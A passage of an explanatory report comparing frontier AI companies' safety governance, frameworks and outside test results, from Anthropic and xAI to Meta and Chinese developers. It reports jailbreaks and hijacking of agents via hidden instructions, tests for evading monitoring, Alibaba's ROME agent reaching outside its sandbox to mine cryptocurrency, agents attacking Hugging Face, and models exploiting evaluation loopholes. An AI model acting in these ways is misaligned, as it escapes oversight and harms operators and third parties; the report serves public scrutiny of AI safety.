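Anthropic also used non-disparagement terms, though more narrowly than OpenAI. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed that some severance agreements had contained them, and that some had not made clear whether the departing employee could mention the agreement. He said Anthropic had been removing the terms since 1 June and would not enforce them against anyone who raised a safety concern. There is no sign that the company threatened to take back vested equity, which was the worst part of OpenAI's practice. But Anthropic began removing the terms two weeks after Vox exposed OpenAI's, so it may well have been responding to the scandal.

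Two employees who resigned in 2026 gave public warnings. Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards, left in February with a letter saying the world was in peril. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and at the company, how hard it is to let values govern actions, but he gave no example. Jacob Coxon resigned in September and a month later gave New York's city council his forecast about losing control of AI.

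These warnings show that some of Anthropic's researchers were very worried. They are much weaker evidence about the company's conduct than William Saunders's testimony about OpenAI, because Saunders described a specific weakness he had seen himself, while Coxon's forecast was about AI in general.

### The Pentagon and the Minab strike

Anthropic began offering Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies in late 2024, in partnership with Amazon and the data company Palantir. In July 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI won similar ones.

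In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and lost the contract. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. The refusal is some of the best evidence that Anthropic will keep to a stated limit when doing so is expensive.

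The limits are narrow, and they allow AI to help choose targets as long as a person makes the final decision. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its technology and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed around 120 children. The Washington Post first reported the link, according to Krishan (2026) in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. The link remains unconfirmed. When Bloomberg asked Amodei about it, he said he didn't know how the military had used the system, and that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had the final say.

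Sabina Nong, who led the institute's evidence-gathering, objected that the red lines restrict types of use and ignore outcomes. She told Krishan that even if Claude had made a mistake in Minab, it would not have crossed a red line. Amodei's answer also raises an enforcement problem, because if he doesn't know how a customer used Claude, he has to rely on that customer's word that a person really made the decision.

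The same criticism applies to much of the industry. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also dropped earlier bans on military work, and xAI and Mistral seek defence contracts. Anthropic's refusal in February doesn't excuse it from monitoring the uses it permits. But critics who fault Anthropic over Minab should also ask the other suppliers what they know about their customers.

### Is Anthropic less safe than it looks?

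Anthropic ranked first, but it has several specific problems, most of which a reader would not expect from the ranking alone. The Trust has less power over the founders than its name and Anthropic's early descriptions suggest. The company withdrew its promise to pause just as its models became much more dangerous, and it narrowed its security standard days before the standard first applied. Its models also broke into three outside organisations.

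These criticisms don't show that Anthropic is less safe than its rivals. OpenAI had a worse breach, Google DeepMind has no independent owner, and both have weakened their own promises to pause. Anthropic's C+ is a modest grade that already allows for serious failings, so the criticism counts more against its reputation than against the grade.

### The promise not to push the frontier

In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. It said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. This was real restraint, since Anthropic gave up the chance to launch a chatbot before ChatGPT.

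A year later Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it advertised as better than its rivals on most common tests. Several people who followed the company closely said they had understood that it would not do this. They reportedly included Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, who thought Amodei had told him that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch.

No written public promise to that effect seems to exist, so the accusation that Anthropic broke a formal commitment is unproven. But if its leaders gave investors and safety researchers this impression, those people had good reason to feel misled. In a fundraising document that TechCrunch described in April 2023, Anthropic also gave potential investors a quite different message, that it expected the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 to get too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

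### Anthropic and the lawmakers

If Anthropic believes it can't slow down alone, one would expect it to support laws that slow every lab. Its record on such laws is better than its main rivals', but less consistent than its essays would suggest.

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and made them liable for catastrophes. Anthropic said it would support the bill only with amendments. It wanted to remove a proposed new regulator and the state's power to penalise a company before any harm had occurred. Legislators adopted many of its suggestions, and critics accused it of weakening the bill. Amodei then told the governor that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he said he wasn't certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

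Anthropic argued in 2024 that nobody yet knew enough to write detailed safety rules, so the state should punish bad outcomes instead. In November 2026, Amodei asked for a law that would let the government block a model's training before the model had harmed anyone. This goes much further than the power Anthropic had earlier wanted removed.

In September 2025, the company endorsed SB 53, the milder bill that became law. It says it would prefer a federal standard, but Amodei argued in the New York Times against a ten-year ban on state AI laws that Congress was considering. This drew criticism from the opposite direction from David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, who accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that would hurt smaller competitors. Anthropic pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main requirements.

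The Future of Life Institute found that leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI made reassuring statements that did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It did not include Anthropic in that criticism.

### Does Anthropic speed up the race?

This charge has the best support of the three, and much of the evidence comes from Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't manage this. A stronger claim, that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models that could cause catastrophic harm, would be much harder to prove. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups has sued the developers over it.

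It is hard to say how much Anthropic has sped up the race. OpenAI and Google would have built powerful models anyway, and Anthropic did hold back Mythos and delay its next model. But a lab that repeatedly takes the lead gives its rivals a reason to hurry, whatever its motives. If rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices when it is ahead, as Amodei argues, they probably also copy its plan to have AI build better AI.

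## Why xAI and Meta have scored low, and where they now differ

Meta now scores higher than xAI on the Future of Life Institute's index, although the two are often treated as equally bad. Kulp (2025), for example, wrote in Fortune, in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, that xAI, Meta and DeepSeek had earned some of the worst grades possible. Meta came last in the first index, in late 2024, but neither company has been last since. In Summer 2026, Meta was fourth of nine with a D+, and xAI was seventh with an F, ahead of DeepSeek and Mistral.

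Meta rose to fourth more because its rivals' scores fell than because its own improved. Its score went up by 0.22 points, but it would have come fourth even with its old score of 1.10, because xAI, which lost 0.52 points, and Z.ai had both dropped below 0.9. Judging by the letter grades, more than a third of the gap that opened between Meta and xAI is in governance, where Meta got a D+ and xAI an F.

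### xAI's thresholds

xAI published a first draft of its safety framework in February 2025. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) applied only to future models "not currently in development" and promised an update within three months. Dataconomy (2025) reported in May that xAI had missed this deadline, and that the draft didn't explain how the company would choose and apply safeguards. The final version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), came out on 20 August, over three months late.

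In the meantime xAI had released Grok 4, which it called the most intelligent model in the world. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that xAI claimed to have tested the model internally but had published no system card or details. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called this "reckless", and Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Both men worked for competitors, and OpenAI had also released GPT-4.1 without a system card, though that was not its best model. xAI published its first model card with the final framework, about six weeks after releasing Grok 4.

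xAI's safety framework relied heavily on MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. To be deployed, a model had to be dishonest less than half the time, which is a very low bar. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post in AI Lab Watch's newsletter, objected that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". The objection is a good one, because a model could answer MASK's questions honestly and still be able to disable the software that monitors it.

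xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), a revision from December, has the same condition and a stricter one, that the model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Both are supposed to be criteria for deployment. But under the heading "Deployment Decisions", xAI writes that it will "balance various factors" and that the benefits of a release may outweigh the risks a benchmark has identified. Its example is sensible: a model that is good at hacking might do more good than harm if only trusted defenders get it. However, the text doesn't limit exceptions to cases like that, or specify who may grant one. xAI could release a model that failed both tests without breaking its own framework. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers therefore called its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

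xAI replaced this text four weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, the company promises to develop or release a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. This supplies the missing link between risk and release, and it also covers development, for which xAI's earlier policy had no halting condition. But both numbers are gone, and xAI still doesn't name anyone who decides what is acceptable. An outsider could have checked the old thresholds against a model card, whereas the new condition is met whenever xAI decides that it is.

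xAI's claims about security changed in a similar way. In December it said that its protections were sufficient to stop theft by "a motivated non-state actor". The June version adds insiders and state-sponsored attackers to the list of those it designs its defences against, but no longer claims that the defences would stop any of them.

### Grok's failures in public

On 8 July 2025, the day before Grok 4's release, Grok's account on X, Musk's social network, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed a code change, live for 16 hours, that had made Grok imitate extremist posts by users. The company had apparently not tested the change well enough to notice its effect before it reached millions of people.

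A worse failure began in late December 2025, when X users used Grok to edit photographs of real people, including minors, so that they appeared undressed. In January 2026 Britain's media regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. X limited the image tool to paying users on 9 January and announced tighter restrictions on pictures of real people a few days later.

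xAI had plenty of warning. Dataconomy had mentioned in May 2025, more than seven months earlier, that Grok would undress photos of women on request. In its December framework, dated while the images were spreading, xAI described its monitoring of Grok on X as a way of "rapidly responding" to risks. That framework mostly concerns catastrophes, so the images didn't necessarily breach it, but they are strong evidence against the claim about monitoring.

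The institute's reviewers cited the images when they gave xAI an F for Current Harms. The institute also noted xAI's commitment to deploy AI for the military "without ideological constraints". The institute had newly added safety incidents and military use to the domain, so some of xAI's fall probably comes from a change in what the index measures. But the harm happened regardless of that change, and an index that left it out would have been hard to take seriously.

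### xAI's safety staff and its owner

CNN reported in January 2026 that several members of xAI's already small safety team had left in the weeks before the image scandal. In February, The Verge quoted a former employee who called safety "a dead org" at the company. Musk answered that safety was everyone's job. That can work if someone also has the time and authority to delay a launch, but xAI has not named such a person.

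xAI's *Trust & Safety* says that the company evaluates safety from the start of training through deployment and "actively" hires safety researchers. But the institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI doesn't seem to have published a headcount for one, which would be an easy way to answer them.

Musk controlled xAI before SpaceX bought it in February 2026, and he also controls SpaceX, so the merger added no one who could overrule him. xAI had given up its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024. SpaceX has since listed its shares and renamed the AI business SpaceXAI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the company pitched Grok 4.5, its first model after the listing, as a tool for coding and office work.

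xAI's model cards now give more space to capabilities. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) is organised around malicious use and loss of control, with separate tests for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* still includes tests of honesty and of refusals to help with weapons, but puts them near the end. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* states that its primary purpose is to detail the model's capabilities.

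### Meta's second framework

Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes at Meta because his shares carry ten votes each. As with Musk at xAI, other shareholders can't outvote him. Meta's advantage over xAI is that it has at least written down who does what below Zuckerberg.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced its 2025 policy in April 2026, gives the release decision to the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk. Another passage requires the chief AI officer's approval, so it isn't clear that the director could release a model alone. It is also unclear what happens if the director wants to hold a model back and the chief AI officer doesn't. When Meta hired Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer in 2025, it also put him in charge of building its most advanced models. The board oversees compliance in general, but the institute's reviewers found that the board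 had no power over deployment.

The table compares the framework with xAI's two latest versions.

| | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, June 2026 | Meta, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on biological or chemical weapons | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | No number | Refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time, and 40% under attack |
| MASK honesty test | Dishonest less than half the time | No number | Scores at least 40% |
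| Condition for release | xAI weighs several factors | xAI finds the risks acceptable | Safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate or lower" |
| Who decides | Not named | Not named | Chief AI officer or director of alignment and risk |

Meta gives its numbers only as examples and may revise them, and they are not demanding. If both companies calculate MASK scores the same way, Meta's limit allows a model to lie somewhat more often than the xAI limit that critics mocked. Unlike xAI, Meta treats MASK as one part of a larger assessment. It first tests whether a model can, for example, finish software tasks that take a professional two hours, or carry out a hidden side task without spoiling the main one. Models that can do such things go on to harder tests, including whether they can get past monitoring software.

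Meta has weakened its promise to stop development but extended it to more cases. Its response to a "critical" risk is now to "Develop with Mitigations" rather than to stop, so work may continue once safeguards have reduced the risk. The promise used to cover only catastrophes that Meta's model would uniquely enable. It now also applies if continued development could "substantially contribute" to one, so Meta can no longer fully excuse itself by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous model.

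The framework also leaves out many dangers because it covers only catastrophes that are impossible with existing tools and whose effects are either immediate or irreparable. Meta says it handles gradual or partly reparable harms elsewhere. The institute's reviewers complained that these criteria narrow the risks in scope. They praised Meta's analysis of threats in general but judged its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate.

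### Testing the Muse models

Meta released the weights of its earlier Llama models but not those of Muse Spark, which succeeded Llama 4 in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had spent nine months rebuilding its training methods and claimed to match Llama 4's abilities with less than a tenth of the computing power.

Because Meta keeps the weights of Muse Spark 1.1, it can enforce safeguards that it could not have enforced on a downloaded copy of Llama. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) describes filters that refuse dangerous requests and systems that look for suspicious patterns in a user's activity over time. Without safeguards, the model reached the "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons, and Meta couldn't rule out the same level for cyberattacks. Meta concluded that the safeguards reduced both risks to "moderate or lower" and released the model.

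Some of the results for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 are impressive. It refused 97.7% of the requests on a biological weapons test, compared with 94.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 69.2% for GPT-5.5. It was also much less capable at hacking, succeeding on 59% of the tasks in one cyber benchmark, while both rivals succeeded on more than 78%. On a test of agents, its rate of misaligned behaviour was 1.1%. Its predecessor's rate was 47.7%, just inside the 50% limit that Meta gives as an example.

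Meta ran most of these tests itself, on its competitors' models as well as its own, and it doesn't describe all of its safeguards for fear of weakening them. Its finding that Muse Spark posed little risk of loss of control also deserves some caution, since Meta admitted to a test incident of its own the next month. Still, the report is more than 100 pages long and includes results where Muse Spark does worse than its rivals. It came out too late to affect the Summer 2026 grade, though the reviewers had already noticed that Meta was doing more internal and external testing. They also noticed that Meta, unlike xAI, had not tested for manipulation.

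### Children, chatbots and a former employee

Meta's D- for Current Harms stems largely from its chatbot rules and has little to do with Muse Spark's test results. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages an error and removed them. According to Reuters, legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the document's rules, so Meta's review process failed to stop the rules.

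One of the institute's reviewers also cited a $375 million jury verdict against Meta over children's safety. The verdict, reached in New Mexico in March 2026, concerned Facebook and Instagram, not chatbots, and Meta said it would appeal. It is relevant to how Meta treats a known risk to its users when fixing it might cost money, but it is little evidence of whether Meta can keep a dangerous model under control.

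The reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but that the company's conduct undermined it. In March 2025 Meta obtained an arbitrator's order barring Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir of working at Facebook, because she had signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left in 2017. Meta called the book false and out of date. Most of the book is not about AI, and she left long before the company had a frontier model, but a safety researcher at Meta would still have good reason to consider the case before speaking out.

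### Conduct, disclosure and disagreement

xAI got an F for Current Harms because of Grok's behavior, which anyone on X could see. The text of xAI's framework also shows that the framework is weak. Secrecy probably played a larger part in the company's F in governance. xAI wrote in December that employees could report breaches of the framework anonymously and would be protected from retaliation, but it has published no full whistleblowing policy. Meta hasn't published one either, but it gave the institute details in the 2026 survey. xAI did not answer that survey, the first it has missed since the index began. Some of the gap between the two companies' governance grades may therefore exist because Meta answered the survey and xAI did not.

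xAI is more open than Meta in one respect. It has published some of Grok's standing instructions, while the reviewers found that Meta had disclosed neither its models' instructions nor a description of how they should behave. Meta's new framework promises such a description for each frontier model.

Both companies got an F for Existential Safety, the domain where disagreeing with the raters can lower a company's grade the most. In its frameworks, xAI calls scenarios in which humans lose control of AI "speculative", and a company with that view would have little reason to publish a detailed plan for them. But Musk has called AI an existential threat and supported California's SB 1047, so he can't easily dismiss the raters' concerns.

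Meta can make the argument more consistently. Its stated aim is "to bring personal superintelligence to everyone", and in its framework it asks staff to consider a model's benefits along with its risks. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) says Meta's protections have to keep pace as its models become more capable. In the framework, Meta now counts loss of control as a catastrophic risk and admits that methods for analysing it are still at an early stage. A difference of opinion can't fully explain Meta's F, because the company accepts this risk and is trying to build superintelligence without having published a credible plan for controlling it.

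## Chinese developers: what outside assessments found

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, unlike xAI and Meta, have never published a safety framework, so outsiders know these three companies mainly through their models. Most of the models are free to download, which makes them unusually easy to test. Since 2025 the US and British governments and an organisation in Beijing have tested them and found safeguards mostly weaker than those of the best American models. The testers learned much less about how the companies make decisions.

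### What the companies have put in writing

The Future of Life Institute found no published tests for dangerous biological, chemical or cyber abilities in DeepSeek's V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. Z.ai, the only one of the three companies to answer the institute's 2026 survey, did slightly better. According to the institute, Z.ai released the same version of GLM-5 that it had put through its final round of safety tests. That rules out testing a cautious version and releasing a different one, but Z.ai gave no details of the tests. Its technical report gives GLM-5's score on finding vulnerabilities in real software (43.2%), but not as part of a risk assessment.

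The institute's reviewers also credited Z.ai with useful systems for responding to incidents, some protection against threats from models it uses internally, and some safety research built into its products. They found no clear governance structure and no whistleblowing channel. They credited Alibaba with having two teams work on safety, one for the Qwen models and one for security across the company, and with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. They faulted Alibaba for what they called retaliation against an employee who had reported a sexual assault.

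### Tests by the US and British governments

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has published most of the government tests. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. Two of the results bear directly on safety:

- A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. With a common one, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests. The US models answered 8%.
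- In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those on leading US models to obey such instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did considerably better in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against it. CAISI also used software to generate new attacks for each model, and GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open models but fewer than the closed American ones.

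GLM-5.2 still had two serious gaps. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working attack on browser software but had no openly malicious purpose, and it never refused. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the US models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct, so the result doesn't show how much they would help someone make a weapon.

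Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test in which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI had the model attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so a real one would be harder to break into. In a separate test with 41 browser vulnerabilities, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, which the best models did about half the time.

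Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The agencies published their findings on 23 July, four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights, and Moonshot released them anyway. Moonshot had published no threshold by which outsiders could judge that decision.

There seems to be no comparable government report on MiniMax or Xiaomi, two other Chinese developers of large models. Neither company is in the Future of Life Institute's index.

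### How far the comparison is fair

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without added filters. In the safeguard tests, the American models had the filters their developers provide to the public. The comparison is fair for a business choosing between downloading GLM-5.2 and paying for Claude, but the result might differ for someone using Z.ai's own service, which CAISI didn't test.

The test also makes open models look safer than they are, because anyone who downloads one can stop it from refusing requests. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. Good refusals are evidence that Z.ai made an effort, but they offer the public little protection from a determined attacker. How much such an attacker can do depends mostly on the model's abilities, which still trail those of the leading American models.

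CAISI's motives deserve some suspicion. President Trump's AI plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, introduced the DeepSeek results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official wants more testing, partly to justify restrictions, and calls for the United States to "degrade China's AI developers". He also writes that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that indecisive leaders at the Commerce Department left the results unpublished for months.

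CAISI has nevertheless published results that favour Chinese companies. It reported GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, and CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The British agency's part in the Kimi K3 test also helps. But Just Security notes that the Kimi K3 report was the British agency's first standalone report on a Chinese model, and that before 2026 the agency had published only on American ones. Some of the gaps in what outsiders know about Chinese models therefore come from the testers' choice of which models to test.

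### Concordia AI's monitoring from Beijing

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation with no obvious reason to favour American companies, provides better support for CAISI's finding that American models led on safeguards. In 2025 it began monitoring models from 15 developers in several countries. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, which summarises the first report, states that only 40% of models scored above 80 out of 100 on a test of safeguards, and 20% scored below 60. Only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 on all the tests, so some other Western models also fell short of that mark.

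Almost all the models did poorly on honesty. Only four scored above 80 on MASK, an honesty benchmark that xAI and Meta have used in their frameworks, and 30% scored below 50. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

### DeepSeek's paper and Alibaba's runaway agent

The companies have occasionally acknowledged safety weaknesses in their own models. In its peer-reviewed paper on R1, published in Nature in September 2025, DeepSeek wrote that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, that better reasoning made such plans more practical, and that further training by users could undo the model's protections. DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and as much better with a separate system that screens conversations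 for risk.

That system protects only people who use DeepSeek's own service. Anyone who downloads R1 gets the moderately safe version, which is roughly what CAISI tested. DeepSeek's account is useful and fairly candid, but the company published it eight months after releasing the model, so nobody could use it to argue for a delay.

DeepSeek's capability figures warrant more caution. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched American models that were two months old. On CAISI's tests, which were fixed in advance and included some that were not public, it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. Overstating a model's ability is a good reason to want outside checks on DeepSeek's safety figures too, though it isn't a safety failing in itself.

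At the end of 2025, an Alibaba research team published a paper about an agent called ROME. During training, the company's firewall had reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. The team at first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. When it compared the times of the alerts with the agent's records, it found that the agent had opened a connection to an outside computer and used Alibaba's chips to mine cryptocurrency, neither of which its task required.

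The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Alibaba had "properly addressed" the incident. A firewall caught the agent, which is better than finding out from a victim. The paper was public more than six months before the Hugging Face breach, so other labs had a detailed warning that an agent in training might reach outside its sandbox for its own purposes.

### Rules on content and rules on catastrophe

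Chinese developers face more binding rules than American ones, but the binding rules mostly concern what a model tells the public.

| Instrument | Legal force | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Binding | Content and data, through registration and security assessments |
| Labelling measures, 2025 | Binding | Marking AI-generated content |
| Basic security standard for generative AI, 2025 | Voluntary, but regulators rely on it | Content and training data |
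| Industry safety commitments, December 2024 | Voluntary | Safety teams, testing and data protection |
| Shanghai's draft testing standard | Draft | Lists catastrophic abilities, but requires tests only for cyberattacks |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, 2025 | Guidance | Both, including weapons and loss of control |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI's framework, 2025 | Voluntary | Catastrophic risk |

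A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to register it and assess its security using the method in the basic security standard. Under the 2024 version, at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers had to be acceptable, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it wasn't supposed to answer. The standard covers dangers ranging from inciting subversion of the state to discrimination and copyright infringement. DeepSeek helped draft the security standard, and Alibaba helped draft the one on labelling.

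Regulators can fine companies up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of turnover, suspend a service, or have an app removed from stores. But the generative AI measures don't cover a model that a company develops without offering it to the public in China, so they would not have applied to ROME during training.

CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English. The content rules may explain this pattern. Such political bias matters to users, but it doesn't show whether a developer could keep a dangerous model under control.

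According to the Future of Life Institute, no binding Chinese national rule or recommended standard explicitly addresses frontier risks. The government's Framework 2.0 comes closest, recommending regular tests for loss of control and singling out the danger of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The institute reads it as a sign that national standards on these risks are coming.

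Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, signed the industry commitments of December 2024. They promised to set up safety teams and red-team their models, but did not promise to name a threshold at which they would stop. One of the institute's reviewers dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

The framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI has thresholds and covers seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, self-copying and deception. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses a red line, its developer must suspend development, release or both. When researchers applied the framework to recent models in 2025, none crossed a red line. The framework resembles those of the American labs, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and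 Z.ai have not published policies committing themselves to it.

### Does the index misread Chinese companies?

The institute itself makes the best case against its grades. It says a company in China may have little reason to publish voluntary promises when it expects the government to set the rules. Companies often follow voluntary standards and even draft regulations, because regulators use the standards to judge compliance and the drafts show which rules are coming. The institute says it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to keep their own promises or follow a government's unfinished rules.

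But the reviewers knew this when they graded, because the institute had given them a summary of Chinese rules for each domain. In the Winter 2025 report, they commended practices that Chinese law requires, such as content labelling and incident reporting (Future of Life Institute). In Summer 2026 the institute wrote that the three companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than safety leadership. The ratings therefore already include credit for following Chinese law. The reviewers objected to leaving the control of very advanced AI entirely to government guidance, which they called "complete passivity".

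The companies have a good defence on content, because their government regulates it, but the reviewers have the better argument on catastrophic risk. A company that followed Framework 2.0 closely would have tested its models for loss of control, and none of the three has published results from such tests. They may have given some to regulators privately. If so, a foreign rater would mark them down for secrecy even though their actual practice was better than their public record suggests.

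Developers outside China are also expected to publish their promises. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that most risk management is voluntary everywhere, so a company's own framework is often the only thing outsiders can hold it to. Z.ai accepted this principle when it promised at Seoul to publish a framework.

### Security, state control and stopping

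Little is known about how well any of these companies protects the models it keeps closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. In one publicly known failure, the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password in January 2025. It contained users' chat histories and secret keys, and DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported it. The database didn't hold model weights, but the exposure shows that DeepSeek had not mastered the basics of RAND's lower security levels.

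The Chinese state clearly has power over these companies, though outsiders can't see how it would use that power in an emergency. According to the Future of Life Institute, Reuters reported in 2025 that Beijing had told DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval. If DeepSeek is still under such an order, its failure to answer a survey from an American nonprofit is weaker evidence about its safety work than the same failure by xAI. US officials accuse DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai of supporting the Chinese military. Alibaba and Z.ai deny it.

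An official who can suspend a chatbot over its political answers could presumably suspend one that helps make weapons. Such a suspension would be a stronger check than a voluntary pause by an American chief executive, if the official noticed the problem in time, but it would not affect copies of an open model that people had already downloaded.

None of the three companies has published a pause commitment. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which most heads of frontier labs have not signed. However, Z.ai has not publicly specified any test result that would make it stop.

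## What outside observers cannot verify

Every grade in the AI Safety Index depends on taking companies at their word, which the Future of Life Institute calls "a significant limitation given the high stakes involved". The institute cannot grade some practices, such as how companies protect model weights, because companies keep them secret, though they have better reasons for some of this secrecy than for the rest.

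### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

Labs have a better excuse for withholding information about security than about other areas. Publishing the full results of a mock break-in would show thieves a lab's weak points. The lab could still say who attempted the break-in, how long they had, and whether they reached the model weights, which would help a thief much less.

Trade secrets explain most of the redactions in risk reports and some of the silence about internal deployment (a company's own use of a model). Details of how staff use an unreleased model would show rivals how far ahead the lab is. Boards keep their minutes private partly so that directors can speak frankly. OpenAI's safety committee twice asked for a delay, which the public knows only because lawyers questioned the committee's chairman, Zico Kolter, under oath.

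Secrecy about safety staffing and computing budgets is harder to defend, because knowing a lab's headcount wouldn't help a thief and would do little for a rival. OpenAI published the share of computing power it had promised its Superalignment team, but the public learned only through unnamed sources that the team hadn't received it.

Contracts with outside testers are also mostly private. The institute's 2026 survey asked companies about each tester's financial ties to them, any role in their governance, and dependence on their business. It found that companies disclosed little about whether testers were free to publish.

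### Models that staff use before outsiders test them

The institute found that only OpenAI had disclosed how its outside testing related to internal deployment. OpenAI said the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", so employees were using the model before outsiders had finished checking it. A model that can run programs on the company's own systems could do harm there before customers see it.

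OpenAI looks bad here because it answered the question. The other companies may have the same gap, or a worse one.

A rule requiring outside tests before release would not cover models that a lab does not intend to release. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

### Why longer reports don't solve this

A company that publishes more still chooses what to publish, and often chooses the testers. The Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay outside testers, and that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests. Payment alone does not necessarily compromise a review, since companies also pay their financial auditors. The danger is greater when the company also sets the questions and can stop publication.

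Safety tests are becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A company could therefore publish all its results in good faith and still mislead readers.

Vague promises also make verification harder. All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. If a policy requires only that risk be "acceptable", even an auditor who sees every document can't tell whether the company broke it.

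### METR's reviews of Anthropic

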